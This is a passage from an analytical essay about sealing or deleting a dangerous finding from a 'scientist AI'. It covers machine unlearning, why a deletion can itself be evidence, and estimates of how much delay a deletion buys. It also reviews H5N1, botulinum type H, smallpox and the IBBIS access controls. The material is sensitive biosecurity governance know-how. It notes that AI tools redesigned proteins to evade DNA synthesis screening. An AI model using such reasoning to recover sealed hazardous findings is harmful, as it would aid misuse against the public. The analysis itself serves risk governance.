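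Computer scientists met a version of this problem when people began asking companies to delete their personal data. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that these requests arrive after a company has deployed a model, so people may be reacting to the model. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes a case in which researchers publish an attack that exposes a minority group in the training data, and members of that group then ask for deletion. Both the pattern of requests and what remains after deletion then depend on the data the company is trying to remove.

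Operators could make the same mistake with R1. Suppose they saw the old Predictor's answer on M and deleted five neighbouring records out of caution, but would have kept all five if the test had been negative. The five gaps would then carry information about R1 even after a perfect retraining.

Gupta and colleagues want unlearning to meet the usual standard, a near match with a fully retrained model, however people choose their deletion requests. According to *Machine Unlearning: A Survey* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), their method relies partly on differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record can have much effect on what the company publishes. If published answers hardly depend on a record, neither do decisions based on those answers. This suits personal data, since a model rarely needs any one customer's record. It would defeat the purpose of a scientist AI, which is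 to let one decisive experiment greatly change its answers.

Operators can at least test the retrained Predictor before they release it. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts Alice, who can react to the effects of other people's deletions, with Bob, who can't. In Bob's case, a company handles all its deletion requests in one batch and publishes the final model, which reveals his personal information. Operators who delete R1 and publish without checking M are in Bob's position. But if they check M and delete more data because they dislike the result, they are steering the dataset again.

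### When the gap is evidence

Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after they allow for everything they can observe. If high earners tend to skip a survey's income question, for example, averaging the answers gives too low a figure. An analyst who knows this can correct for it, and can also guess that a person who left the question blank is probably well paid.

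A scientist AI could make the second analyst's guess. For each position i in the dataset, the 2026 paper defines a selection variable X_i, whose value is the statement that fills that position. Conditioning on the dataset means conditioning on

(X_1 = x_1 and x_1 is true) and … and (X_n = x_n and x_n is true)

so the posterior takes account of which statements the dataset contains as well as the fact that they are true. One theory might say that records enter regardless of their content. Another might say that somebody strikes out positive results on M. Under the second, a missing record is informative, and how informative depends on how likely it is that the laboratory ran the test at all. With R3 still in the dataset, the figures for M are:

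| Probability that the laboratory ran the test | M if operators delete only positive results | M if they delete every result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

In the case described in the bottom row, the deletion has achieved nothing. A remaining equipment booking or test kit invoice could be enough to put the system in that position.

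Retraining doesn't help, because 0.92 is the correct answer for that dataset. "The posterior without R1" can mean either what the system would believe if nobody had run the test, which is 0.40, or what it should believe given a dataset from which somebody has removed the record. An honest Predictor tries to estimate the second. The two agree only when the decision to delete doesn't depend on the outcome, as with a fixed exclusion rule that also covers negative results.

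The table is based on a Predictor with an exact model of the operators' behavior. A real Predictor would have to learn that behavior from internal messages about deletions or from other subjects in which positive results are oddly scarce. Deleting one result from a large dataset might leave too little of a pattern to learn from, but routine deletions would be easier to detect.

### How much delay a deletion buys

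A defender of deletion can accept all of this and reply that deletion only has to make rediscovery slow or expensive enough to deter the people who would misuse M, or to give others time to prepare. I think that is the right standard, but it makes the value of a deletion depend on facts about M that vary greatly between findings.

Two measurements would settle most of it. The first is the probability of the finding after removal, here 0.40. The second is the number of further experiments needed to restore it. If p is the probability now and p* is the level that counts as restored, that number is roughly

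n ≈ (logit p* − logit p) / E[ln LR]

where E[ln LR] is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that one experiment yields if the finding is true. For the test of M it is 0.9 × ln 18 + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ 2.38. Getting from 0.40 back to 0.92 takes about 1.2 runs, compared with about 2.0 runs from 0.10. R3 has therefore already done a good part of the work.

If a run takes an afternoon, deleting R1 delays its reconstruction by only a day or two, and deleting the MegaSyn list would have caused an even shorter delay. If a run takes two years and a specialised laboratory, deleting R1 delays its reconstruction by more than two years, which might be long enough to develop a treatment, even without R1.

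Blocking the test of M everywhere would only delay its recovery. If ordinary research in the field multiplied the odds on M by 1.5 each year, the probability of M would return to about 0.92 after seven years, without anyone having done an experiment that looked dangerous.

The number of runs also excludes the effort of finding a mechanism worth testing. An attacker who picked at random from the 200 suspect mechanisms would have a 10 per cent chance of picking one that works. An attacker with a stolen copy of the cleaned Predictor would see that M has a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.10, and would start with M. The operators should therefore compare a deleted finding's probability with those of its neighbours, as well as with its own earlier probability.

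*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes, without data, an experiment that could supply both measurements, though it was designed for a different purpose. The experiment would remove a known result from a model along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to the result. The model would then have to derive the result again from only basic axioms and tools. Yang would begin with theorems, where software can check the proof, and algorithms, where hidden tests can check the program. The experiment would measure how often the model succeeds, whether traces of the removed material leak through, and how much general ability the model keeps.

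A successful derivation is good news for Yang, who wants to know whether AI systems can really make discoveries, but for operators who have deleted a finding, it means the deletion failed. Operators could run the same trial on harmless results that were once as surprising as R1, and record how much computation and how many experiments the system needed each time. They should let the Explainer run for as long as a determined user could, because a longer run may produce a finding that a quick answer misses. They would also have to repeat the trial with every new Predictor, since each one learns from a larger dataset than the last.

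## How sealed findings have fared in human science

If deleting R1 only delays the danger, the operators might prefer to seal it and keep it for an emergency. Biologists, journals and governments have sealed dangerous findings and materials, in one case for more than four decades. They have repeatedly had trouble deciding who gets access and when to end the secrecy.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, *Science* was considering a paper from Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and *Nature* was considering one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both papers described versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, recommended leaving out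 details that could help somebody misuse the work. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then.

The board was trying to release the finding but seal part of the result. Selected scientists would have received the full details, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, but nobody had set up a system for giving them access. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to the cuts on condition that the US government develop such a system.

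In March 2012, after the researchers presented more data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting and revised their papers, the board changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. In April, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed to publication, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. The board had first recommended the cuts in December, so the findings stayed sealed for about four months.

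The majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the work in the near term. They expected the data to help officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold useful health information. The minority thought that somebody could misuse Fouchier's paper almost immediately, and that surveillance wasn't good enough for defenders to benefit soon. The 18 members disagreed even though they had all read the same papers and questioned the same authors. A scaffold might estimate such risks more consistently than a committee, but somebody would still have to choose its threshold.

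Outsiders couldn't fully check why the board had changed its mind, because some of its evidence came from a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild.

Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Without one, it could only publish the details or withhold them, which would also keep them from most defenders. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a working seal would have held. The board also wanted researchers to identify such problems well before they had a manuscript ready. With a scientist AI, engineers can still choose a compartment at that stage.

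### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, researchers led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they had found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it, according to the public radio station KNKX (2014). Arnon's team said that the available antitoxins didn't work on the new type, which they called type H. They published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the toxin's gene sequence, so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin existed, as CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* explained. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

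Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no life science paper redacted over security concerns before the one they discussed. To publish it, the journal had to waive its usual requirement for sequence information.

Accounts differ on who wanted the sequence withheld, so a scientist who wanted it released would have had trouble working out whom to persuade. KNKX reported that the editors had agreed to a request from Arnon. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that Arnon told a newspaper the federal government's recommendations had been clear about the risks of publishing. The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published* reported that several federal agencies approved publication provided that the authors left the sequence out. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, told the journal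 that his side had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor placed any conditions on publication.

Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the withheld sequence to the scientific record once somebody had developed an antitoxin for type H.

That plan relied on the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, had already called the new type "purported". CIDRAP reported that researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin later found the toxin to be much less of a threat than the first papers had suggested. According to *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*, it has a hybrid structure resembling types A and F, and type A antitoxin, which already existed while the journal was waiting for a treatment,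 neutralises it.

Sealing the sequence probably made the mistake harder to catch. A specialist who saw the sequence might have noticed the resemblance to type A and asked for another test. Publishing the sequence wouldn't have settled the question, because testing an antitoxin also requires the toxin. But without it, other scientists had little more than the team's word for an alarming claim. A scientist AI would record such a claim as a communication act, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

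Fouchier told Branswell that the team could have held back the papers until an antitoxin was ready. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, replied that the discovery was important enough to report promptly. Waiting would have kept potential attackers from learning that type H existed, but it would also have kept researchers outside the team from finding the team's mistake.

### Smallpox and temporary retention

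The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two stocks of the live virus remain, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one at a federal laboratory in Russia. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that WHO planned to destroy both in 1993. In 1996 the Assembly set a new date, then postponed it repeatedly to allow research on countermeasures, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*

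In 2002, the World Health Assembly noted that the research wouldn't be finished that year and authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the smallpox virus (*Smallpox eradication*, 2002). It decided against destruction again in 2005 (Tanne, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, 2005). WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes a 2007 request for a major review of the research in 2010. In 2011, after two days of heated debate, the Assembly rejected a US plan for a five-year delay and put off destruction for another three years. WHO must inspect the Atlanta repository every two years and did so in April and May 2026, so the stock there still exists 33 years after the first deadline for destroying it.

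KFF, a US health policy organisation, describes the dispute as between "destructionists", who think the world would be safer without the last of the virus, and "retentionists", who want more research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The retentionists' concern is reasonable, since many people have no immunity now that routine vaccination has stopped. But the United States and Russia, which hold the virus, led the campaign to keep it.

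Each delay may have seemed worth a small additional risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an escape or theft is 0.1 per cent a year. A three-year extension then carries a risk of about 0.3 per cent, while 33 years carry a risk of about 3.2 per cent. An assembly that votes on one extension at a time never has to decide whether the whole period is worth the risk.

The operators of a scientist AI could set a date for deleting R1. But the deadlines for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks haven't led to their destruction, because the body that set the deadlines could also postpone them. A date for R1 would be more likely to hold if the operators allowed only one extension, or if people who had no use for the result had to approve any extension.

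Destruction also protects less as DNA synthesis improves. If somebody could rebuild the virus from its genetic sequence, destroying the last samples wouldn't remove the threat. Defenders would lose less too, because they could recreate the virus when they needed it. Destroying R1 would likewise protect less, and defenders would lose less, if the test of M is quick to repeat.

### Permanent gatekeeping for a 2025 paper

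In late 2023, the Microsoft researchers Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz discovered that publicly available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software at DNA synthesis companies missed them. They kept the discovery confidential while the companies and other partners improved the software. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the first fixes took a week or two, and that deciding what to publish then took between a year and a half and nearly two years.

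Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure, and others warned against releasing details. When the team submitted a paper to *Science* without some of the more sensitive material, the peer reviewers asked for it. The team proposed to deposit it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that would control access indefinitely. *Science* accepted this and published the paper in October 2025.

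Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an article by Horvitz, sets out the rules for access to the deposit, which has three tiers, from the redesigned sequences to the software that produced them. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms.

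The team decided what to withhold by asking how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who already had the public tools. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that most people with a reason to want the data should be able to meet the requirements. When IBBIS rejects an applicant, it gives its reasons, and the applicant can challenge them.

Controlled access seems to have let the team publish more. Alexanian said the *Science* paper restored a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint had left out. The evidence also made the paper more convincing to scientists who had read many warnings about AI and biology with little data behind them.

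Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also describes provisions for declassification "when risks subside", but doesn't say what evidence would show that they have.

The arrangement is only a year old, so it is too early to tell whether a seal of this kind lasts. The same researchers have used it again for the supplementary data of their July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). One worry is that the number of people who know the material can only grow. If IBBIS approved 20 people a year, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of passing the material on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 per cent in the first year and about 18 per cent in the tenth, when 200 people would have the material.

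### Biosecurity data levels

After it had the results, the IBBIS team spent much of its time deciding what to seal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) says researchers should decide this before collecting any data. It proposes five biosecurity data levels, based on how much each type of data could help an AI system acquire dangerous abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms.

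The controls become stricter at each level. At level 1, data providers would manage access and keep logs. They would also verify users' identities at level 2 and approve each use at level 3, and level 4 would require screening in advance. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data and only checked outputs leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data might have to stay there, because its weights could contain some of what it had learned.

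An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules for newly created data only. A project's lead scientist would classify its data at the start, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board or its delegates would review the more worrying experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues included deadlines and appeals because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and researchers have found it hard or impossible to appeal their decisions.

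They also want the arbiter to be independent of the agencies that fund research. In the bird flu case, the head of NIH approved publication of work that NIH had funded (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Publication may well have been the right decision, but a funder has an interest in showing that its research was worth doing. The developers of a scientist AI would have a similar interest in releasing its most impressive findings.

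The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a version for *Science*, recommended that governments set up expert panels to make such exceptions. A reply from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), supports the levels but argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it mattered most. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using early data before WHO declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

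Approved researchers could have used the restricted data throughout, so the levels would have done less harm than complete secrecy. But a new outbreak brings in people from other fields, and many of them wouldn't have had approval in January.

Nobody yet knows how much data the restrictions need to cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, asks whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls must be broader. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. They cite Evo 2's poor results on the viruses left out of its training, but concede that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from less sensitive data.

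### Opening a seal on R1

Before sealing R1, the operators of a scientist AI should name the people who can unseal it and the conditions for doing so, and check whether those conditions already hold. The journal might never have needed to withhold the sequence if it had asked an independent laboratory to test type H against the existing antitoxins.

The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose five people hold keys, each with a 90 per cent chance of being reachable on a given day and a 1 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the result. If one key is enough, the chance that at least one of the five would misuse it is about 5 per cent. If all five keys are necessary, misuse is extremely unlikely, but the operators have only a 59 per cent chance of being able to open the seal that day. If any three are enough, that chance rises to 99 per cent, and the chance that three or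 more keyholders would misuse the result is about one in 100,000. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, but a serious outbreak could make several of them unreachable at once.

Early in an outbreak, the keyholders could release R1 to a few vetted researchers, and a panel could decide on wider access once it knew more about the threat. This would avoid much of the delay raised as a concern in the University of Virginia reply, and if the alarm proved mistaken, only ten people would have seen the result.

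A result is harder to seal in a world model than in a paper in one important way. Editors can cut a gene sequence from a paper without changing the rest of the text, but once a Predictor has trained on R1, the result affects its answers about everything that depends on M. An editor's cut also leaves the paper's conclusion in place, which makes sense when the danger is in the method, but for M most of the danger is in the conclusion.

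The closest equivalent to the IBBIS deposit would be to keep R1 out of training and have the scaffold add the locked record to a user's queries once the keyholders approved the request. Because the Predictor is stateless, the operators could stop using R1 as soon as an emergency ended, but anyone who had seen the answers would still know them.

A world model could also help the operators decide when a seal is no longer necessary. Given the type H sequence and data on known toxins, a good model might have estimated that type A antitoxin was likely to work and identified a way to test this. After each training run, the operators could use the model to reassess every sealed result in a closed session, with only the keyholders able to see the answers.
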